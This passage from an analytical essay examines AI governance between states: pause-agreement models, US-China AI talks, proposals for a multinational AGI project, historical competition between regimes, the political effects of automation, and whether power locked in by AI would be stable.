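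Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that developing countries set up a joint competition authority. Many of the companies it would regulate are worth more on the stock market than a single developing country produces in a year, and their home governments have little reason to restrain them because they benefit from the companies' foreign profits. The European Union can police American technology companies in a way that no single European country could. Korinek and Stiglitz also want shorter patents and more publicly funded research, with the results free for anyone to use.

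They argue that rich countries should accept such rules in their own interest, because poor countries might otherwise turn against globalisation. That threat worries the leading country less if its factories no longer need foreign materials or customers. The global minimum tax shows that a large state can already escape much of an international agreement. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15 percent. In June 2025, after American lawmakers proposed a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the minimum tax's main provisions.

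### How long an agreement stays possible

Rules on AI development face the same problem as the Baruch Plan, because each side has to be able to respond in time if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long such an agreement would last. In its model, a leading country and a follower both pause the development of more capable AI, continue safety research, and pay for inspections. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race and 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause, so both have a strong reason to agree. However, each would do best by advancing secretly while the other waited.

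The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gets fewer of these as the gap closes. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheated later would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began cheating a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years. As the time to detect cheating shrinks, the two countries need more frequent inspections, which cost more. After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

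In Gan's model, a pause agreement between the United States and China would last 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make any agreement impossible. All of these durations are much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project scenario that the model examines.

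A large lead makes an agreement easier to enforce because the follower takes longer to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. But a large lead also gives the follower less to gain from agreeing. In Gan's example, two countries expect equal control after an open race. Each values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and undetected cheating at 3.2, so a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If the follower expected only 35 percent of the control, under Gan's formulas it would value cooperation at 1.96 and a race at 0.64, and deterring it would require a 48 percent chance of being caught.

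With a 12-month catch-up time, enough inspection to reach 48 percent would cost each country about 1.49. The follower would refuse because it would gain only 1.32 from the agreement. The leader would gain 1.68, just enough to cover its own costs and the follower's shortfall. A safety agreement may therefore require sharing the gains, and the best time to offer a share is at the start.

Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and cheating for illustration, so the exact months mean little. The model also has an equilibrium in which both countries race even though they could have cooperated. At the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which a nervous government might not accept. Leicht argues that a pause treating both countries equally would hurt the United States more, because it has bet more on AGI,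 and would give China time to improve its chips.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The talks so far have been about much smaller steps than a pause. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described the agreement in nearly the same terms.

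Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release and to keep humans in control. His remarks did not make clear whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which operations the understanding covers or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

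Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also said an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan's and Bessent's remarks suggest that a lead makes Washington more willing to talk but not to make concessions. The two governments also disagree about who should make international rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

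Foreign policy experts had low expectations for international AI governance even before the autumn. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran from April to June 2026, asking respondents to predict the state of AI in 2035. It drew 362 responses, though only 237 people answered every section. More than 80 percent expected little coherence in the rules that govern AI. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, the median answer was 29. Respondents thought a binding treaty would most likely start with an agreement between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* calls a "dim prospect". More than 70 percent expected a serious AI accident to make the rules more coherent.

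Respondents were split on how concentrated AI development will be. Some 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. Concentration was expected by 32 percent of respondents aged 65 and over, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Respondents were less divided on economic gains, with 68 percent expecting advanced economies or a small number of private actors to receive most of the benefit.

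The survey records what one group expects. The Council recruited mostly its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84 percent of respondents who gave a location were in North America. The question about concentration was about who can build advanced AI, and three companies in one country would count as three actors. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how the world's output will be divided among states.

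### Whether the first AGI project would become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill and others, argues that if states fail to agree on rules, the first organisation to build AGI might end up making them. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it will obey, and the simplest choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent rival projects. The board could give power back, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

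Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over. A government's own project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the project shared its model. This would be harder if the project belonged to a group that included most of the countries able to make such threats.

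From this, Forethought derives several proposals, which it describes as weakly held. They would become more desirable if a world government were a real possibility, though other considerations might outweigh them:

- Governments should lead the project, and several should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The members should be democracies. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept global democratic control, and it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. In the countries likeliest to join, only 31 percent did.
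- The first set of rules should expire after a fixed number of years, so that members can write better ones with the help of advanced AI.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, larger for larger countries.
- Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

The voting proposal fixes each country's share of votes to avoid two problems. If each country had one vote, a citizen of Uruguay would have about 100 times the influence of an American. If each person had one vote, a country could seize control by multiplying its population, which may become easy if digital minds count as citizens. Fixed shares prevent this but become unfair if populations change. Suppose two countries start with 100 million people and 10 percent of the votes each, and one grows to a billion. Each of its citizens would then have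 a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other. Forethought acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

One objection to the plan for several governments to share control is that it makes a world government more likely. Forethought itself says that a project with more members has fewer rivals able to stop it. The plan therefore relies on its members, rather than outside rivals, to restrain the project, and they can only do so if they have real control over the AI. A partner with 5 percent of the votes and no access to the data centres could do little if the United States decided to ignore the board.

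The case for leaving out non-democracies is also open to question. Forethought argues that expanding power from one ruler to 100 million voters matters far more than expanding it from hundreds of millions of voters to all eight billion people, because the first step increases the number of people with a say 100-million-fold and the second only about tenfold. This comparison ignores how much people's interests differ. The seven billion people left out would include nearly everyone in the countries that expect to gain least from AI, as well as the people of China, the country best able to sabotage the project. Forethought proposes offering outsiders benefits and reassurance, but a promise to respect a country's sovereignty is harder to believe when it comes from a project strong enough to break that promise.

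The argument also depends on speed, because the first project would have to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Forethought claims only that current evidence cannot rule this out, which is fair.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought cites, is a precedent for temporary rules. The United States controlled 61 percent of the votes when Intelsat began under interim terms in 1964. The permanent agreement limited any member to 40 percent from 1973. The Americans gave up their majority partly because other countries could build their own satellites or refuse to use Intelsat's. A board in control of superintelligence could decline to renegotiate when its term ran out, and by then it might not need anything that other countries could withhold.

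## What competition between political regimes does

Regime competition is the pressure a regime faces from rivals that could defeat it, outgrow it, attract its people or serve as a comparison. Almost every government in history has felt this pressure, but a governing board that needed nothing from other countries would have escaped it. It differs from war, which can leave both regimes in place, as it did when England and the Dutch Republic fought from 1665 to 1667, mainly over trade. Regime competition can also be intense in peacetime, as it was between East and West Germany for forty years.

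Trade rivalry threatens firms and jobs rather than regimes. American carmakers lost many customers to Japanese ones in the 1980s, but few Americans wanted Japan's constitution as a result. Party competition takes place within a single regime, so the losers of an election leave office while the rules they lost under stay in force.

### Four channels

The oldest form of pressure is the threat of conquest. A ruler facing it needs weapons and soldiers, and therefore output to tax. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854. The government that took power in 1868 introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873, largely to make the country strong enough to stay independent.

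Emigration limits what a ruler can take from people. If a weaver produces 100 a year, could keep 80 abroad and would lose the equivalent of 10 a year by moving, the ruler can take at most 30 before the weaver leaves. Investors can often move money faster than weavers can move, so a ruler who wants to keep capital has to be even more careful about taxing or seizing it.

A ruler can also keep people by making it harder to leave. About 3.6 million East Germans, mostly young and skilled, moved to West Germany before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, according to *Guns and Butter?* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011). A wall that raised the weaver's cost of leaving to 70 would let the ruler take 90.

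Citizens can compare their lives with those of people abroad without travelling. Many Eastern Europeans, for example, could watch Western television. Their governments could not match Western living standards, so in the 1970s they expanded social benefits and tried to supply more consumer goods. By 1989, East Germany was spending about a quarter of its public budget on subsidies for everyday goods. A ruler who can't afford this has to censor foreign media or explain away the gap in living standards.

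Foreign powers can pressure a regime directly, through occupation, sanctions or aid, and a ruler who depends on one of them has to keep it satisfied. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe after 1945. When it collapsed, many African dictators lost the aid they had used to pay their supporters.

All these pressures leave a ruler some choice between treating people better and controlling them more tightly. Historians disagree about how often competition has led rulers to treat people better.

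### Europe's many states and China's empire

At its height, the Roman Empire ruled roughly four fifths of Europe's people, and no later state has ruled more than about a fifth of them for long. China spent most of the same two thousand years under one empire. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern growth became possible because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. European rulers with dangerous neighbours had to bargain with the merchants, towns and nobles who paid for their wars.

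In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that European rulers could not suppress new ideas because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. Descartes wrote most of his work in the Netherlands, and Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. Scholars across Europe also corresponded and read one another's books, so a new idea could reach an audience as large as an empire's, but no single ruler could ban it. Explorers could also seek support from more than one ruler. Spain agreed to pay for Columbus's voyage after Portugal turned him down, but when the Ming court ended China's ocean expeditions in the 1430s, its captains had no other court to approach.

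Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) explains military innovation with a model in which two rulers compete for a prize. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total force. With a prize worth 100 and equal costs, each ruler spends 25, and both learn to make better guns and ships in the process. If one ruler has to pay nine times as much for the same force, each spends only 9. The weaker ruler then has a one-in-ten chance of winning and an expected net gain of 1. If the fixed cost of keeping an army is more than 1, the weaker ruler gives up, and the stronger one has no reason to improve its weapons.

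Hoffman finds that China was at war about as often as France or England between 1500 and 1800, but almost always against nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. In the 1770s, the British government collected roughly twenty times as much tax per head, measured in silver, as the Chinese government did. Hoffman's model implies that if output became concentrated, most of the effort rivals put into competing would disappear well before the last rival did, because that effort depends on how evenly matched they are.

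Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) is the best-known challenge to this kind of explanation. Pomeranz argues that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century, and that its markets worked at least as well. If so, imperial unity had done little economic harm by then. Pomeranz attributes Britain's later lead mainly to coal deposits close to its industries and to land in the Americas. By 1830, replacing Britain's cotton imports from the Americas with home-grown wool would have taken over 23 million acres, more than all of Britain's cropland and pasture.

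Supporters of the competition thesis can answer that Europeans took the American land with weapons improved by their rivalry. Later estimates of output per head by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues also date Europe's divergence from China earlier, to the first half of the eighteenth century. But Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years by then, and for much of that time it was poorer than China. India was also divided among warring states in the eighteenth century and had no industrial revolution. Within Europe, Germany and Italy were divided into many states and industrialised later than Britain.

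China's own history gives some support to the idea that rivalry between states encourages innovation, since the Song dynasty (960–1279), one of China's most inventive periods, faced powerful rival states to the north. Political division was probably one of several conditions for Europe's growth, but historians can't say how much it contributed because they have only one industrial revolution to study.

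### Great powers and waves of regime change

Competition between great powers also changes the regimes of countries that take no part in it. Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) traces twentieth-century waves of regime change to four moments when great powers suddenly rose or fell: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. Right after such a shock, the rising powers can occupy other states or buy influence in them more easily than usual. Governments elsewhere also copy the winner, because a war or a slump shows which regimes cope well under strain. Many countries became democracies after 1918, and many admired fascism in the 1930s, when Germany recovered from the Depression faster than the United States.

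In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Gunitsky tested this idea statistically. Shifts in the great powers' shares of total power helped explain the waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after controlling for domestic conditions and imitation among neighbours. For democracy, the result was much the same whether he measured power by GDP or by an index of military and industrial strength.

Many of the new democracies failed within a few years. Gunitsky compares the waves to a stock market bubble. For a short time, the pressure to democratise is strong enough that even countries with deep class or ethnic conflicts and no democratic experience become democracies, and these often revert once the pressure fades.

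The Soviet collapse fits the theory least well, as Kyle Lascurettes argued in a discussion of Gunitsky's book (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, 2019). On Gunitsky's own index, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s and lost most of its power between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall. Regime change may therefore have caused the loss of power. Gunitsky replied that Soviet reforms may well have started the decline, but that its effects on other countries resembled those of earlier shocks. This is a fair answer for Africa, but it works less well for Eastern Europe, whose revolutions were part of the decline.

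Waves of democracy may also arise without shocks. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, simulated the political history of every independent country from 1789 to 2023 a thousand times, using the same rules throughout. The simulated world had about as many waves as the real one. Unchanging rules could therefore have produced the waves, but this doesn't establish that they did, and countries in the simulation still imitate one another. When Randahl ran the simulation forward, the world was more democratic in 2100 than in 2023 in only 45 percent of runs.

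Gunitsky thinks democracy's success in the twentieth century owed a lot to luck, because two democratic great powers rose while partly sheltered from attack. A country whose output doubled every year would gain power faster than any state he studied. His theory implies that other countries would then copy its regime, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

### The Soviet threat and Western incomes

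Norway's parliament rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and again in 1915. It passed one in 1919, the year the Norwegian Labour Party joined the Communist International, Moscow's organisation of revolutionary parties. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) uses party archives and parliamentary records to show that employers and conservative politicians gave way because they feared revolution. When the fear subsided around 1923, politicians dropped the reforms they had not yet enacted.

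Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared countries around the world. Those facing a greater revolutionary threat, judged partly by which labour movements Moscow had invited to join the Comintern, cut working hours by more in the following years. Their hours were still shorter at the end of the Cold War.

Sant'Anna and Weller (2019), in *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, looked for a similar effect on inequality in 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1990. They listed 41 events, such as communist revolutions and Soviet invasions, and gave each more weight the closer it was to a country's capital. The share of national income going to the richest 1 percent fell after nearby events. By their estimate, the Soviet suppression of the 1953 uprising in East Berlin lowered that share by 0.08 percentage points in France and by 0.19 in Denmark, which is closer to Berlin.

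These effects are small compared with the richest 1 percent's average share of income, which was about 8 percent. Even the highest level of threat in the data would imply a fall of only about half a percentage point in that share. The total effect may have been larger, because the method removes anything that changed in all 17 countries at once, including a shared fear of communism.

Obinger and Schmitt studied social spending in 16 Western European and five Eastern bloc countries from 1961 to 1989. When spending in the rival bloc rose by an extra 1 percent of GDP, a country's own spending rose by an extra 0.28 percent of GDP the next year. The link was strong in the 1970s and absent in the 1960s. For the Western countries alone, they found a clear effect in the 1970s but not over the whole period.

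Competition may have put more pressure on the weaker side. Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme?*, concludes that rivalry influenced pensions far more in East Germany than in West Germany. Obinger and Schmitt add that the Eastern bloc's welfare spending outgrew its economies, and that many historians think this helped bring down its regimes.

Inequality in the West has risen since the 1980s, as the theory would predict once communism lost its appeal. But the economist Branko Milanovic, in Social Europe's *Did Socialism Keep Capitalism Equal?*, points out that new technology, competition from Chinese workers, tax cuts for the rich and weaker trade unions came at about the same time. Milanovic thinks fear of communism was one of several factors, which seems right given the size of the measured effects. The evidence is most direct for the years after 1917, when people who had opposed reforms explained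 why they now supported them.

### Conscription, arms races and harsh states

Where the main danger was invasion, rulers often had more to gain from coercion than from concessions. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew out of rulers' preparations for war. Rulers needed money, grain and men, and they built tax offices, police forces and standing armies to extract them. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

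The regimes that disappeared were not always the worst to live under. Polish nobles elected their king, and any one of them could block legislation in parliament. This protected the nobles from the king but left the country with a small army. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria, all with much stronger monarchies, had divided Poland among themselves.

Competition also gave Stalin a reason to industrialise regardless of the harm. In 1931, he said that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. His government seized grain to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery, and the famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. Germany invaded in 1941, and the Soviet Union survived. Historians still dispute whether a less brutal policy could have armed the country equally well.

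Competition between regimes favours whatever helps a state win. It has favoured free and prosperous societies when winning depended on people whom a ruler could not simply coerce, such as lenders, inventors and skilled workers.

### When output no longer depends on citizens

Under full automation, a government could lose much less revenue by oppressing its people. Suppose a government collects a fifth of output, and its people produce 1,000 a year if they can study, trade and speak freely but only 600 if they can't. Repression then cuts its revenue from 200 to 120, and an otherwise identical rival that left its people free could spend two thirds more on arms. If robots add 9,000 a year whether or not people are free, repression cuts revenue only from 2,000 to 1,920, and the rival's advantage shrinks to about 4 percent.

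Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that capable AI and robots would end the mutual dependence of elites and workers, giving elites a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms, including public education. Binder compares the result to a petrostate, a country whose government lives on oil revenue. In Binder's view, governments became accountable partly because they needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and full automation would remove both needs. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series, arguing that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will have little incentive to invest in people.

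| Source of pressure | What a ruler needs now | What a ruler would need under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers | Machines, energy and a few loyal people to direct them |
| Emigration | Workers and investors who choose to stay | Investors who choose to stay |
| Comparison by citizens | A public content enough not to strike or revolt | A public content enough not to revolt, unless machines do the policing |
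| Foreign powers | A patron's approval | A patron's approval |

Emigration would also put less pressure on governments for another reason. Countries now accept many migrants for their labour, so people whose labour is no longer wanted might have nowhere to go. Owners of machines could still move their capital, and governments would keep competing to please them.

The record of oil states supports part of the argument. Michael Ross calculated in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since 1980, oil-producing states have been about 50 percent more likely than other states to be autocracies. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo traced countries back to before they produced oil and found that, on average, oil had not made them more autocratic. Many had already been dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil may do more to preserve a regime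 than to change it. If automation has the same effect, a country's regime at the time it automates would matter a great deal.

An automated state would differ from an oil state in at least two ways. Oil states depend on foreign customers, equipment and often military protection, which give outsiders some influence over them. A state whose factories made everything it needed would not have these ties. But governments usually own the oil under their territory, whereas machines might have millions of private owners. A government that had to tax those owners would still need their consent, or at least their cooperation.

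Pensioners are probably the best evidence against the intelligence curse. Most neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Voting rights could protect everyone else in the same way if governments kept holding fair elections and obeying the results. It is hard to know whether they would, because workers and soldiers won many of those rights when rulers needed their labor and military service.

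Freedom could also remain useful for reasons unrelated to labour. A government that punishes criticism learns about its mistakes late, however productive its factories are. AI advisers might give a dictator accurate information, but only if the dictator had allowed someone to build them to do so.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards despotism by making surveillance cheap. It could also weaken the state by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them.

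A society can therefore lose the benefits of regime competition in two ways. Rival governments can disappear, as they would if one country outgrew all the others. Or they can remain while competition stops rewarding good government, which could happen even if every country kept its present share of world output.

Competition between states with automated economies might put those that give more to their citizens at a disadvantage. Suppose two such states start with equal economies. One invests half of its output and grows by 35 percent a year. The other invests 45 percent, gives 5 percent to its citizens and grows by 31 percent. The first economy is about 35 percent larger than the second after ten years and more than 80 percent larger after twenty. Today, government spending on schools and hospitals partly pays for itself because educated and healthy people produce more. In the automated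 economy, it would not raise output at all, so two rivals that both wanted to give more to their citizens might need a treaty to do so safely.

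## Whether power is more stable when no rival regime remains

A country that outgrew all the others would escape most of the pressure that rival regimes create. Scholars disagree about whether power would then be stable, partly because they use "stability" to mean three different things: a lasting ranking of states, a lasting regime inside the dominant state, or the absence of war. A dominant state is one with much more economic and military power than any other.

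A state's regime, its rank among states, and peace can each last while another fails. Britain kept its parliamentary monarchy while the American and German economies overtook its own. The Ming dynasty lost China to the Manchus in 1644, but China remained the strongest state in East Asia. The Soviet Union lost both its regime and its rank in 1991 without a war between great powers. The United States kept its constitution and its rank after the Cold War, yet Monteiro calculates in *Unrest Assured* that it was at war for 13 of the next 22 years. Monteiro avoids the word "stability". The theorist Kenneth Waltz defined it in 1964 as durability plus peaceful adjustment and later dropped peace from the definition, so two scholars who both call a system stable may mean different things.

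### The argument for greater stability

The argument that power would last longer without rivals has three premises:

1. No other state can defeat or outgrow the dominant one.
2. No foreign model or refuge sustains opposition at home.
3. Machines enforce the government's rules, so it no longer depends on soldiers, police and officials who might change sides.

Most research on whether other states can challenge a dominant one dates from the years after the Soviet collapse, when many scholars expected new great powers to appear soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American predominance would be durable and peaceful. Opposing a state that far ahead is difficult and risky. If it has 40 units of military strength and six others have 10 each, four of them must act together just to match it, and the first to move faces it alone. Most states therefore do better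 by siding with it. Once it takes a side in a local quarrel, everyone knows who will win, so fewer quarrels become wars. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

This theory describes a world of many independent states. Monteiro points out that if one state could control how all the others behave abroad, the result would be a hierarchy, and theories of a single great power would no longer apply. Those theories are therefore a better guide to a country with a quarter or half of world output than to one with 90 percent.

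In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised his argument about what would happen if a state without rivals were totalitarian, demanding complete subservience from its people. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China's let people live more normally after Mao, so a totalitarian regime that wants to last must find successors who will not soften it. But while freer countries exist, it must also let future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later wrote that the trips had shaken his faith in the Soviet system. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to fall behind, so its future leaders would not need such exposure. Its subjects would also have no freer country to compare with their own, as The Volokh Conspiracy,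 a blog by law professors, notes.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that his estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. Much of this 250-fold difference follows from the definition, since there can be no world government while nearly 200 countries remain independent. The estimates therefore show how much Caplan fears a world government, but they are little evidence of how much rivals shorten a regime's life.

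North Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that foreign examples weaken a regime. Its government has lasted more than 75 years beside a far richer and freer South Korea by sealing the border and passing power from father to son. A commenter on Caplan's post also argued that a would-be dictator under a world government could not use a foreign enemy, the usual excuse, to justify emergency powers. That is a fair point, although rulers have usually been able to blame domestic enemies instead.

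### Enforcing rules with machines

Succession would be less of a problem for a regime if AI took over from its leaders. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to lock in a distribution of power or a set of rules, so that it could no longer be changed for a very long time. Institutions could store a detailed description of their goals without losing any of it, and AI systems could pursue those goals and check one another against the stored original. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

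A government can protect its rules from random errors by storing several copies. If each copy has a 1 percent chance a year of picking up an error, and machines restore every copy each year to the version most of them share, then most of three copies would pick up errors in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, this would happen about once in 2 billion years. But this protects only against errors that occur independently. A flaw in the software that all the copies depend on, or an insider able to rewrite them together, would corrupt eleven copies as easily as one.

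Rules are harder to apply than to store, because rules written in 2030 will not cover most of what exists in 2130. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing AI systems that understand what the rules' writers wanted, and consulting fresh copies of them when a case is unclear. It is an open question whether those copies would judge an unfamiliar world as the writers would have, but a human court has the same difficulty, and its members also change.

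Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because of the possibility of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case because it rested largely on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report supplied much of the missing reasoning, but its argument is mainly about what is technically possible, and less about whether anyone would manage to set up such an institution.

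80,000 Hours thinks permanent totalitarian rule is unlikely. It lists three obstacles that such regimes have faced: foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession. AI could help a dictator with all three by providing a military lead, making surveillance cheap and pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator's death. For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours estimates a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that a leader or group then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, for a combined chance of about 0.3 percent.

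The last figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If one country had already outgrown everyone able to resist, and its chance of success were 50 percent instead of 5, the total would be about 3 percent. 80,000 Hours also describes an easier route, in which a dictatorship entrenches itself in one large country without conquering any other. It thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Rival states would survive, but they might be unable to do much for the people living under the dictatorship.

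### The argument that dominance decays

Robert Gilpin argued in *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981), a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics*, that the cost of keeping a dominant position tends to rise faster than the dominant state's ability to pay for it. The state has to pay for armed forces, support for allies and foreign aid, none of which adds to its productive capacity, while other countries learn its techniques and catch up.

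Automation would not necessarily end this problem. In the earlier example, an automated economy grows by 35 percent a year when it invests half of its output. If the dominant state spends a tenth of its output on policing the world and therefore invests only 40 percent, it grows by 27 percent. A country a tenth of its size that invests half would catch up in about 38 years. The dominant state could forbid others to invest that much, but it would have to pay to enforce the ban. If a country grows faster as it gets larger, however, the smaller country would probably never catch up, and Gilpin's mechanism would fail.

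In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson looked for the causes of decline inside the state. He reasoned that a lobby whose members earn 1 percent of national income receives the whole benefit of a rule that favours it but bears only 1 percent of the cost, so it will push for a rule that brings it $1 billion even if the rule costs the country almost $100 billion. Lobbies take a long time to organise, so the countries that have been stable longest have the most of them. Olson thought this helped explain why Britain grew slowly after 1945 while Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had destroyed the old lobbies, grew fast. A state without rivals would never suffer such a defeat, and no foreign competitor would expose its inefficient firms.

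But Britain lost its position through slow growth only because other countries grew faster. A state with no competitors could stagnate for centuries and still keep its position. Olson's theory gives a reason to expect a protected economy to perform badly, but not to expect its government to fall.

Monteiro's objection concerns peace. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often turn to the other. Without a second great power, a small state that refuses the dominant state's demands must give in or arm itself, and arming may provoke the attack it fears. If the dominant state withdraws instead, middle-ranking powers may fight one another. Monteiro supports this with a count of wars:

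| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time between such wars | 4 years | 15 years | 5.5 years |

The first row makes the years since 1990 look by far the worst, because the United States is the only great power in the count and it was often at war. The last row, calculated from Monteiro's totals, uses calendar time and makes the period before 1945 look worse. Wohlforth (2012) complained that Monteiro's measure was a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By other measures, such as an individual's chance of dying in organised violence, he considered the period the most peaceful since the seventeenth century. He accepted that his own theory covered only the major powers and had to assume that the United States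 would stay engaged. The two positions are compatible, because dominance can prevent wars between the strongest states and still make it easier to attack weak ones.

Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that one state's dominance can last in a nuclear world, depending on that state's strategy. States with nuclear weapons are fairly safe from invasion, so they have less need to overtake the leader, provided that it lets them grow. A leader that used automation to outgrow everyone else would be doing roughly the opposite.

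Rulers are usually most at risk from people close to them. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. These figures are about leaders, and a coup often leaves the regime in place. Foreign governments were also involved in some of the coups. Even so, most of these rulers would probably have been in almost as much danger without foreign enemies.

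### Qin China, Tokugawa Japan and the United States after 1991

Between 230 and 221 BCE, the state of Qin conquered the six other large Chinese states. The only remaining military threat was from nomads on the northern frontier. The First Emperor moved powerful families to his capital, melted down captured weapons and imposed one script and one set of weights and measures.

Qin Shi Huang, who unified China by conquering six rival states, died in 210 BCE. According to the historian Sima Qian, the chancellor Li Si and the palace official Zhao Gao forged an order telling the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The next year, a group of conscripts who faced execution for arriving late rebelled, and the revolt spread until rebels had restored kings in all six states. Zhao Gao had Li Si executed and then drove the new emperor to suicide. The last Qin ruler surrendered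 about 15 years after unification.

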